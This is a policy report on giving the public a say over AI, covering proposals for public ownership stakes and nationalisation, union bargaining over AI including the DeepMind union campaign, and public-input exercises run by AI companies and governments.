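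OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund in April that would give every citizen a stake in economic growth from AI, which is a claim on profits, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic proposed national funds that would hold stakes in AI, partly to "shape the sector's behavior" (quoted in the Sanders bill). That would require votes or some other influence over the companies. Altman told Sanders that he supported the general idea and objected only to the 50% figure, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026).

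Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect voluntary deals to produce either non-voting shares or a revenue-sharing contract that a later administration could cancel. They also suspect the companies would get lighter regulation in return. They have no evidence of such a bargain, but the public would find it hard to discover one made in private negotiations.

### Full nationalisation

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes further than Sanders in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published on 30 October by the news site Zeteo. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that its current owners cannot be trusted with it. Some readers thought he wanted to bail the companies out. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

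The Defense Production Act lets the president direct companies to give priority to defence orders, but it is a doubtful basis for taking ownership of them. When Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, found that whether the act applied depended on exactly what the government demanded. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property expire the following year.

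The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic were each seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion in mid-2026, so buying both at that price would have cost about $2 trillion. The Washington Examiner calls the Sanders tax a seizure too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that governments may collect taxes in kind, and they cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But Maryland took a tenth of the shells, and no court has decided whether Congress may take half of a company as a tax.

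Nationalisation would give the government full voting control of AI companies, but it would also remove their ability to refuse its requests. Anthropic could not have kept its ban on mass surveillance if the Pentagon had owned it. Congress could write such limits into the nationalisation law, but a president acting alone under the Defense Production Act would have little reason to impose them.

Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, claims that AI companies want the state involved because they hope to escape lawsuits, for instance over copyright. But Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) points out that neither Altman nor Amodei has called for nationalisation.

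### Conflicts of interest and political misuse

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects to making the federal government a shareholder in AI companies, which it already regulates and buys from. If a new safety rule reduced the value of these companies by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and the amount available for each American would fall by about $100 a year. Politicians might therefore hesitate to pass the rule.

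One reply is that the government already receives 21% of these profits through federal tax. But if it also received half of the after-tax profits as an owner, its share of each extra dollar of profit would rise from 21 cents to about 60 cents.

A public owner has more reason than private shareholders to give up some profit for safety, because governments pay for harm that shareholders can ignore. If an AI-assisted attack closes hospitals, for example, the public bears much of the cost. This argument is more convincing for a disaster that might happen next year than for one that might happen after several elections.

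A government could avoid the conflict by building its own models. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) presents this as the better approach. However, Switzerland's experience with Apertus suggests that a public model might stay well behind the frontier.

Politicians could also misuse the votes. Wilkins and Tucker accept that one government might always side with management and another might use board seats to enrich the president's family. The commission's independence may not prevent this, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. A president who controlled the commission could pressure every leading American developer at once, which would weaken the protection against a coup that having several separate companies can give.

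Wilkins and Tucker want Congress to supervise the government's votes as closely as it supervises regulation. They reject the advice to wait for a better government, because AI is developing too quickly. They also cite the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender created under President Hoover in 1932 and greatly expanded under President Roosevelt.

The administration is seeking control of companies anyway. In July 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly demanded 51% of a battery start-up, Pure Lithium, which offered 9.9% instead. The Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* questions whether any law authorised the demand. A statute that required published votes and prohibited conflicts of interest would at least improve on deals like this.

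### Investment and developers outside the fund

Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect the Sanders bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. A tax on existing shares does not by itself make the next data centre less profitable, but the rule that keeps the fund's stake at half when a company issues new shares makes it harder to pay for one. Suppose a company worth $200 billion sells new shares to raise $20 billion. The company is then worth $220 billion and the fund still owns half, so the fund gains $10 billion without paying anything. The new investors will insist on $20 billion worth of shares for their money, so the existing private owners lose $10 billion.

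Companies would probably borrow more and sell fewer shares, which would be difficult for a developer without steady profits. A start-up with $190 million in AI revenue would also have a strong reason to stop growing. Sanders may not see this as a defect, since he says the public must be able to slow AI down.

An existing company would not necessarily escape the bill by moving abroad. The bill would still treat it as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and it did substantial business there. A new company that American researchers founded in London or Singapore would be much harder to reach.

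The bill's definition of an AI company does not exclude foreign ones, but the Treasury could hardly force China's DeepSeek to issue shares. A developer that gave its models away and earned less than $200 million from AI would be exempt, however capable the models were. The fund's directors could vote against publishing an American company's model weights, but if they were outvoted, owning half of the company would not help the fund get the weights back.

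## Collective bargaining over AI at work and inside AI companies

Workers can influence a company without owning any of it, because the company needs their labour. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates binding terms with an employer for a group of workers. Unions in the United States and Canada already bargain over AI with organisations that use it. At Google DeepMind, which develops AI, staff are still trying to get a union recognised.

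### How a union gains a say

A union must first become the workers' recognised representative, either with the employer's agreement or by winning a legal process. In the United States, the employer must then bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. It does not have to accept any particular demand, but it generally cannot change those terms on its own until negotiations reach a deadlock.

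An employer can refuse to bargain over many other subjects. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a cleaning company had dropped a nursing home as a customer and dismissed the staff who worked there. The US Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers but not over the decision itself. An employer that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions might similarly have to negotiate severance pay but not the purchase.

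Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence* criticises this "effects bargaining" because it starts after the technology has eliminated jobs. Workers usually know better than managers how their work gets done, so they could improve a system if the company involved them before introducing it.

Enforcement is also weak. American employers who break the main labour law pay no fines, according to the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank with close links to unions. An employer can therefore attend meetings for months without intending to agree to anything. The threat of a strike gives it a stronger reason to compromise, because it would lose money every day its staff refused to work.

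### A model of bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict the result of a negotiation in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Suppose that workers and a firm can produce something together and have to agree on how to divide it. Each side has a fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. The workers might live on unemployment benefits or find other jobs, and the firm might hire other people or use machines. If the two sides bargain equally well, each gets its fallback plus half of the remaining gain:

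workers' share = workers' fallback + ½ × (joint product − both fallbacks)

In this invented example, the joint product is always 100.

| | Workers' fallback | Firm's fallback | Remaining gain | Workers get | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| AI can do much of the work | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Workers also get better benefits | 35 | 60 | 5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

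In the second row, the workers all keep their jobs and produce as much as before, but they lose almost half of their income because the firm could replace them with AI.

Better benefits recover less than a third of the loss, because each extra unit of benefits raises the workers' share by only half a unit. Even higher benefits could not restore the original 55, because the workers' fallback would have to reach 70 and the two fallbacks would then add up to 130. The two sides produce only 100 together, so the firm would use AI instead and the workers would live on their benefits. A larger joint product would help more. If AI raised it to 150 and the workers' fallback stayed at 20, the workers would get 55 again, though the firm would get 95.

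Under the model, a union is also more likely to win an AI clause if workers gain more from it than the firm loses. Suppose that advance notice of new systems is worth three units to the workers and the firm loses one unit by giving it. Both sides gain if the firm agrees to give notice in exchange for slightly lower wages. If a veto over new systems is worth 10 units to the workers but the firm would lose 40, the firm would rather pay higher wages than grant one.

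### AI clauses in recent contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won their first major protections against AI in 2023, after strikes of 148 and 118 days. Their 2026 agreements build on those protections, according to a summary for employers on the legal website Mondaq. American contracts now cover notice, consent, limits on use and job protection, though few are strong on all four.

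Film and television companies must notify the WGA in writing if they license its members' scripts to another company for training a commercial, publicly available AI system. The union can then discuss the licence and payment for it. The companies must also meet the union regularly to discuss how they use generative AI. TheWrap reports that management at the streaming service CBS News 24/7 must notify the union before introducing any new generative AI system.

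Consent clauses give individual workers more control. Under SAG-AFTRA's agreement, a producer needs an actor's consent for certain uses of a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of the actor's voice or appearance. The agreement also covers payment, replicas of children, and how companies store and transfer the files. Staff at CBS News 24/7 can keep their names off any work that AI produced, but this doesn't stop the network from publishing it.

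Few clauses limit AI use directly. A producer must bargain with SAG-AFTRA before giving a human role to a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character that replaces an actor. This makes synthetic performers slower and perhaps more expensive to use, but does not ban them. The Directors Guild's 2026 agreement strengthens directors' creative authority over AI-generated footage.

The CBS contract also requires the network to give two weeks' notice of layoffs or pay instead, and workers laid off because of AI receive 1.5 times the standard severance. If the standard payment were 10 weeks' wages, the network would owe an extra five weeks' wages, which it would recover within five weeks by no longer paying the employee. The clause therefore helps people who are laid off but is unlikely to prevent layoffs, and management could claim that a layoff had another cause. The union has only 60 members,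 who won the contract after a one-day walkout, although the dispute was mainly about pay, schedules and severance.

Some general job protections can also apply to AI. Under the agreement Oakland's city workers negotiated in August 2025, the city must give up to 35 days' notice of layoffs and cannot replace laid-off workers with contractors, volunteers or temporary part-time staff, according to SEIU Local 1021's *Tentative Agreement Summary & Next Steps* (2025). That list does not include software, so the city might still be able to replace a laid-off clerk with an AI system. Another Oakland union, IFPTE Local 21 (2025), won better reports on the city's contracts with outside firms, which could reveal when a department starts buying AI services to do its employees' work. These protections may not last, because the city's union contracts were due to expire on 30 June 2026. BriefGlance's *Oakland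 City Workers Rally Against Contract Proposals Amid Expiration Deadline* (2026) reports that the unions accused the city of proposing cuts to health care and pensions.

### Kaiser Permanente's task force

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider with more than 240,000 employees, negotiated the most detailed of these arrangements. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. In 2025 managers and union representatives spent more than 150 hours discussing AI in a special group, as Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe. (Kochan is not a neutral observer, having presented the two sides with a plan for involving workers before the talks began.)

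The unions and management disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the moment managers identified a problem and began to consider solutions. Management doubted this was practical, because some plans were confidential and many parts of the organisation made decisions about technology.

Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions compromised on a task force with five members from each side. According to their *AI and Technology* (2025), the task force will discuss AI projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, and may discuss the use of AI in hiring, performance evaluation and discipline. It can make recommendations but cannot block a project. The agreement also requires Kaiser to tell the unions about any new AI that it will use to monitor productivity or performance. Staff can suggest uses of AI through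 more than 3,500 existing teams of workers and managers.

The task force could still influence technology if managers listen to it. Kochan and colleagues say that poor worker involvement often causes the delays managers want to avoid, so Kaiser has some reason to listen. But the unions have no remedy if Kaiser ignores a recommendation.

Kaiser Permanente and the unions settled AI more easily than pay. They agreed on the AI text in August 2025, but the wider dispute led to two work stoppages, including a five-week strike in California and Hawaii, according to Maui Now. The unions ratified 52 local contracts in the spring of 2026, as Kaiser Permanente (2026) told its employees. Many terms moved from the national agreement into those contracts, so a union can file a formal complaint when Kaiser breaks those terms, according to one of the unions, OFNHP (2026). The partnership that supports the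 joint teams is less secure. In March 2026 Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions (2026) agreed to discuss how to rebuild it, and they have until 31 December to finish unless they extend the talks.

### The Ontario hospital arbitration

In August 2026 a Canadian arbitration board rejected a union's request for notice of hospitals' "anticipated" use of AI, Global News reports. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union had made the request on behalf of 14,000 hospital employees. The board thought the existing contract language on technological change was sufficient. It also found that the new duty would be too "onerous", because high-tech equipment so often contains AI and suppliers often keep the details secret.

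The request was wider than the clauses at CBS and Kaiser. CBS has to give notice only of new generative AI systems, and Kaiser only of AI that monitors staff. A hospital could probably keep a list of such systems much more easily than predict every future use of AI in its scanners. The board's argument about suppliers' secrets is weaker, since a hospital can tell its staff that it plans to buy a system without revealing how it works.

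Ontario's hospital workers also had less bargaining power than CBS staff. The province prohibits them from striking and sends unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. This protects patients, but it leaves the union with no way to impose losses on employers that refuse its demands. Arbitrators tend to follow what other employers have already accepted, so a new kind of clause may have to appear in other contracts before arbitrators will impose it.

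### Works councils and worker directors in Germany

German law lets workers gain a say over technology without a strike. The staff of any private workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to represent them. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and if the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021 a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

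This power is limited. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT without the works council's agreement. The employees used their own accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did and was not monitoring them. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have a council, but those that do tend to be large and employ roughly four in ten private-sector workers.

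In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (2019), Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes combined a 2016 survey of German workplaces with employment records. Workplaces with a works council used somewhat less digital technology than otherwise similar ones, but councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding work. This would make sense if workers accept machines that spare them unpleasant tasks and resist other machines. However, the study compares workplaces at one point in time, so those with councils might have differed in some other way.

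Large German companies must also give employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Workers hold a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. But the shareholders normally choose the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie.

The best evidence on worker directors comes from Germany, which abolished the requirement that workers hold one-third of supervisory board seats for small stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after that date. Companies with worker directors had about 40–50% more fixed capital, such as buildings and machines, and outsourced less of their work. Their wages were no higher, and their profits were not clearly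 different.

These results contradict the common fear that investors will put less money into a company whose workers have a vote. They also suggest that giving workers a minority of board seats does not greatly increase their power, since it apparently did not raise their pay. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer reached a similar conclusion about Finland in *Voice at Work* (2021). A 1991 law there gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees the right to representation on a board or advisory council. Productivity rose slightly, while job quality and wages hardly changed. None of these studies covers frontier AI, so they are weak evidence about whether worker directors would delay a dangerous model.

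### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI developer. Their campaign is mainly about military customers.

Google employees had some success with a similar protest in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Other companies continued the work, and the US military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the war with Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

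Later protests achieved less. Google and Amazon share a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus to supply Israel's government and military with AI and cloud services. In 2024 Google fired 28 employees who had protested against the contract, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped the promise about weapons and surveillance.

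In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had refused similar terms two months earlier. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google says that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

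The following week, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition. This figure reveals little about opinion in the whole office, because employees who did not belong to the CWU had no vote. The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly as representatives of about 1,000 staff. The workers had four main demands:

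- Google should stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.
- It should restore its promise about weapons and surveillance.
- An independent body should oversee the company's ethics.
- Employees should be able to refuse to work on a project for moral reasons.

Some employees also discussed a "research strike", in which they would continue their other work but stop making significant improvements to products such as Gemini. This could hurt a developer with close competitors without interrupting service for customers. But Google might not notice a small research strike, because it would be difficult to distinguish from ordinary slow progress.

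On 19 May Google rejected voluntary recognition but offered to meet the unions through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This opened a period of 20 working days for talks, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks failed, and John Chadfield, a CWU official, complained that Google had treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise".

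Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who supported the union, resigned in October over the military contracts. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Liguori also published her employment contract, which banned her for life from disparaging the company. By early November Google had promised easier terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). A few weeks later it was considering changes to existing contracts too. British law already prevents employers from using contracts to silence some kinds of whistleblowing, but it might not protect criticism of a lawful military contract.

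On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions asked the committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot. Google replied that it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union.

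As of 1 December the ballot had no date. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that about 1,200 employees would be covered and that the unions need more Yes votes than No votes. The organisers hope that more than half of the office will vote.

### What British law lets the union negotiate

Even if the unions win the ballot, they may not gain a say over who Google's customers are. When a British employer has to recognise a union against its will, the law requires it to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. According to Steinhorn, this limit is Google's main legal argument. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* also reports that the proposed bargaining would not cover business strategy or corporate governance. Google could agree to discuss its military contracts but would not have to.

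The law on strikes creates another problem. A British union is protected from being sued over a strike only if the strike is part of a trade dispute, meaning one mainly about employment matters such as working conditions or the allocation of duties. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a better case if it had asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse such work. The House of Lords later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment dispute so easily.

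Of the DeepMind workers' demands, the right to refuse a project has the best legal prospects because it concerns their own duties. It is also one of the least effective, since if 100 of the 1,200 employees refused to work on a military system, Google could assign the work to the others or move it to the United States. Ending the contracts would have much more effect, but that is the demand Google can most easily refuse to discuss.

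The researchers have some bargaining power that does not depend on these rules. They are hard to replace, and Steinhorn says DeepMind has not had layoffs in years because it worries so much about losing them. In Nash's model, Google's fallback without them is still low. Some DeepMind employees want to unionise now because they expect companies to claim soon that AI can replace researchers too.

### Whether bargaining reaches AI development

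Nearly all of the AI clauses that unions have won apply to deployers. A hospital or a television network can promise its staff not to use a model in certain ways, but it cannot control how OpenAI trains the next one. The WGA's clause on licensing scripts comes closest to governing development, because it covers training data. But it applies only when a studio sells a licence, so it does not help writers if a developer copies their scripts without one.

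Employers that use AI could indirectly influence its developers if enough labor contracts included the same requirement. For example, if many employers had to explain AI decisions to their staff, developers would have a reason to build models that could explain their decisions reliably. Contracts currently differ so much, and cover so few people, that this pressure is probably small.

A union at DeepMind could influence AI development directly, but only at one company. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have signed similar agreements with the Pentagon, according to Nolan. A refusal by Google would therefore not stop the US military from using AI, just as Google's withdrawal did not end Project Maven. The organisers hope that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will unionise too, and unions at several developers could achieve more than a union at one.

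It is also debatable whether a union veto over military contracts would be democratic. Voters elected neither the technology executives whom Hegseth criticised nor DeepMind's researchers, and only a union's members can replace its leaders. But a parliament could overrule a union by changing labour law, so the veto might count as democratic steering in a limited sense.

The case for a union is stronger where the union supplies information or protects people who do. Liguori argues that AI regulation will fail unless workers have the power to speak, since they see new technology before anyone else. OpenAI, for example, knew about the Medicare portal breach for weeks before Australia did. A union could negotiate a right for workers to report such incidents to regulators without losing their jobs.

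### Workers without a union

Most workers cannot negotiate any AI clause because they have no union. In 2024 only 6% of American private-sector workers belonged to one, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). The rate is 3.7% in computing and mathematical jobs, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. In Britain about 12% of private-sector workers are union members, down from nearly 22% thirty years ago, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. In Austria, by contrast, industry-wide agreements cover about 98% of employees.

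Workers without this protection may not be told when AI is monitoring them. In a survey of more than 1,200 workers by the American union federation AFL-CIO, 94% said employers should tell them about such monitoring, but only 7% said their employer had disclosed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). Some employers that disclosed nothing presumably don't monitor their staff with AI, so the survey does not show how many do it secretly.

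Unions also represent people who already have jobs, so a severance clause does not help a graduate who cannot find work. American labour law also excludes independent contractors and most managers. Patients take no part in negotiations over their hospital's use of AI, although nurses may share some of their interests.

Britain has made it easier for unions to recruit. Since 30 October 2026, employers have had to negotiate access with a union that wants to meet their staff, and a company that persistently refuses could be fined up to £500,000. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google reached such an agreement with the union Prospect within days. The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not those at DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. It lets Prospect ask employees to join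 but does not oblige Google to bargain with the union.

### Proposals to strengthen bargaining

In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (30 November 2026), EPI argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs and need unions to turn this knowledge into enforceable protections. Its main recommendation is that Congress strengthen bargaining through laws such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act.

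The PRO Act would introduce fines for employers who violate workers' rights, and it would let arbitrators settle a first contract if the employer and the union could not agree on one. It would also override state laws that allow workers to benefit from a union contract without paying towards its cost, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Six ways the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act* explains. These changes would help more workers get a contract, but they would not require employers to bargain over whether to buy an AI system.

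The Center for American Progress' *State and local policymakers can raise standards and build power for workers* proposes requiring public employers to negotiate with unions before introducing AI. States could adopt this rule without Congress because they control bargaining by their own employees and those of local governments. A city would have to negotiate but could still refuse the union's demands.

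Another proposal would give workers a say even where they have no union. Commonplace's *Breaking AI's Black Box* recommends that companies with at least 500 employees give advance notice of any AI system that affects pay, hours or working conditions. Before using the system, the companies would have to consult their workers and explain the final decision in writing. These requirements would cover more than half of the American workforce, far more than unions do. But management would still make the decision, so workers would gain information and some delay but not the power to refuse.

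Bargaining could also cover a whole industry, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* and the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* recommend. A hotel that agrees to limit AI may lose customers to a cheaper competitor that has not, but no hotel gains this advantage if all of them have to follow the same rule. Industry boards with worker and employer members could set such standards. California created one for fast food in 2023, though its agreement would have to be much more detailed to deal with software that changes every few months.

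Employers object that these reforms would slow them down and take decisions away from the people responsible for the business. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposes the PRO Act partly because arbitrators could impose a contract the employer never accepted. It also objects that the bill would treat many independent contractors as employees. Kaiser's managers were concerned about confidential plans and scattered decisions. Ontario's arbitrators thought a broad notice rule would be nearly impossible to follow.

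The concern about delay is reasonable for urgent security updates, which a law could exempt. It is less convincing for AI that ranks job applicants or sets work schedules, because employers normally plan such systems months in advance. The German evidence also gives little reason to expect that more worker influence would stop companies from investing.

The House of Representatives passed the PRO Act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate has never passed it. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but the bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

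## Citizens deciding directly through assemblies, public input and ballots

Union members can bargain over AI only with their own employer, and voters mostly have to rely on legislators. Some companies and governments have consulted the public directly about AI, but they have usually kept the decision for themselves. In November 2026, however, voters in dozens of American towns made binding decisions about data centres.

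### The Democracy Levels

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for distinguishing between consulting people and giving them power. It revises a 2024 version and is based on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Each level transfers more of a decision from a "unilateral authority", such as a company's management or a government agency, to a democratic process.

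| Level | Who starts the process and sets the question? | Who decides? | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority | The authority | No public process |
| 1 | The authority, whenever it likes | The authority, after hearing the public | No |
| 2 | The authority | Participants write a complete rule | Yes, unless the authority vetoes or amends it on grounds fixed in advance |
| 3 | The authority | Participants | Yes, if the decision is feasible and answers the question |
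| 4 | A condition agreed in advance, such as a planned release | Participants | Yes |
| 5 | The democratic system itself | Several democratic bodies that check each other | Yes |

At Level 3 a company can avoid an awkward question by never asking it, but at Level 4 the condition starts the process automatically. The same company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues want the public to decide only some questions, and they see the best case for transferring power where a decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot opt out. One of their examples is the safety standard that a model must meet before release.

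A high level does not guarantee a good process, since participants may be unrepresentative or badly informed. Meta's Oversight Board is at Level 4 for its binding rulings on individual posts, but it was not designed to represent the public. Its advice on Meta's general policies is only at Level 1.

Companies can also take back power they have given to users. From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its rules and promised to follow the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Turnout fell short of the roughly 300 million needed to make the result binding, and Facebook ended the votes.

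### What AI companies have asked the public

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. The teams could only advise the company.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a larger experiment that year. They invited about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. According to Anthropic (2023), they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the researchers condensed into 75 principles.

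Anthropic calls such a set of principles a constitution and uses one to train its Claude models. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's version shared about half of its values with the one Anthropic had written. Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a research model on the public's principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's. The public's model did equally well on language and reasoning tasks and showed less bias on nine social dimensions. But Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used only one of the public's principles to train a model it released.

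In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour, and they thank colleagues and outside reviewers for contributing. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2026) criticises the constitution for not mentioning the 2023 experiment, although half of the public's values had differed from the company's. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, since a principle can be missing from a list only because nobody thought of it. Abiri argues more convincingly that publishing a constitution does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

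OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choice. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

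OpenAI's staff and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company accepted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The public therefore influenced the rules for OpenAI's models but had no say over whether the company released the models. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI chose the prompts and had already trained the model that did the ranking on human preference data. OpenAI admits that it never showed participants the final proposals, so it cannot be sure that it understood their views.

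In November 2025 Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, held a forum to learn how people thought AI agents should be used. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the forum brought together a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it as a deliberative poll, which surveys people before and after they study and discuss a subject. Like Meta's earlier forums, it was a Level 1 exercise and gave participants no power over any product or release.

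### Whether these exercises are market research

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own deliberative method, described OpenAI's grants as "market research masquerading as a public good". It argued that the experiments had no connection to the company's decisions about releasing models, which continued to favour fast growth. It also doubted the quality of the answers. The public's proposals to Anthropic included "AI should be more convenient", which suggests that some participants had learned little about the subject before they voted.

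Meta's forum fits the description particularly well, because one of its two main questions was where users saw the most value in AI agents, which any company would want to know before launching a product. According to Democracy Technologies, an earlier Meta forum was the first deliberative poll started by a private company to collect opinions relevant to its products.

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work for Meta, reply that companies and governments have to practise before they can safely hand over important decisions to the public. Companies can experiment faster than governments, and governments could later adopt whatever works. Anthropic's experiment has already shown that developers can train a useful model on principles written by the public, so a regulator that wanted to use such principles would know it was possible. OpenAI also published its participants' answers, so other researchers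 can test better ways of using them.

Rose (2026), who used to work on Meta's forums, admits in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that companies treated the early exercises as "nice to have" and kept them away from their main decisions. Rose thinks this could change because public anxiety about AI has become a commercial risk.

The exercises have produced useful methods but no transfer of power. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was still at Level 1, two years after the company's first grants. Moving to Level 2 would not be technically difficult. The company would only have to announce beforehand the grounds on which it could reject the public's rules, and then adopt every rule it did not reject on those grounds.

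### Assemblies and panels on public policy

Snohomish County, near Seattle, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its own government should use AI. According to Barrett and Greene, the organisers posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. Twenty-nine residents then spent about 40 hours over three weekends studying and discussing the subject. They made 35 recommendations on matters such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the county council will consider making them law. If it does, they will bind the county in its use of AI but not the companies that develop it.

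The European Union held a broader panel on democracy that covered AI among other topics. Around 150 citizens chosen by lot met for three sessions over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations in November 2026. The Commission will use them to "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

In October 2025 Stanford researchers held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions about people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part. The researchers compared them with control groups, which makes it easier to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the news. But Colorado's legislature did not have to follow the results, and the state has since repealed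 and replaced the law.

All three exercises were at Level 1. They dealt more with laws and public services than the companies' forums did, but gave participants no more power.

### The case for choosing citizens by lot

Members of an assembly chosen by lot have no campaign to pay for and no seat to defend, so lobbyists have less to offer them. They also have more reason than most voters to study a difficult subject, because each casts one vote in 29 or 150 instead of one in millions. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne argues that such assemblies could protect people from the loss of influence that Drago and Laine predict, and that elections are too slow to do so.

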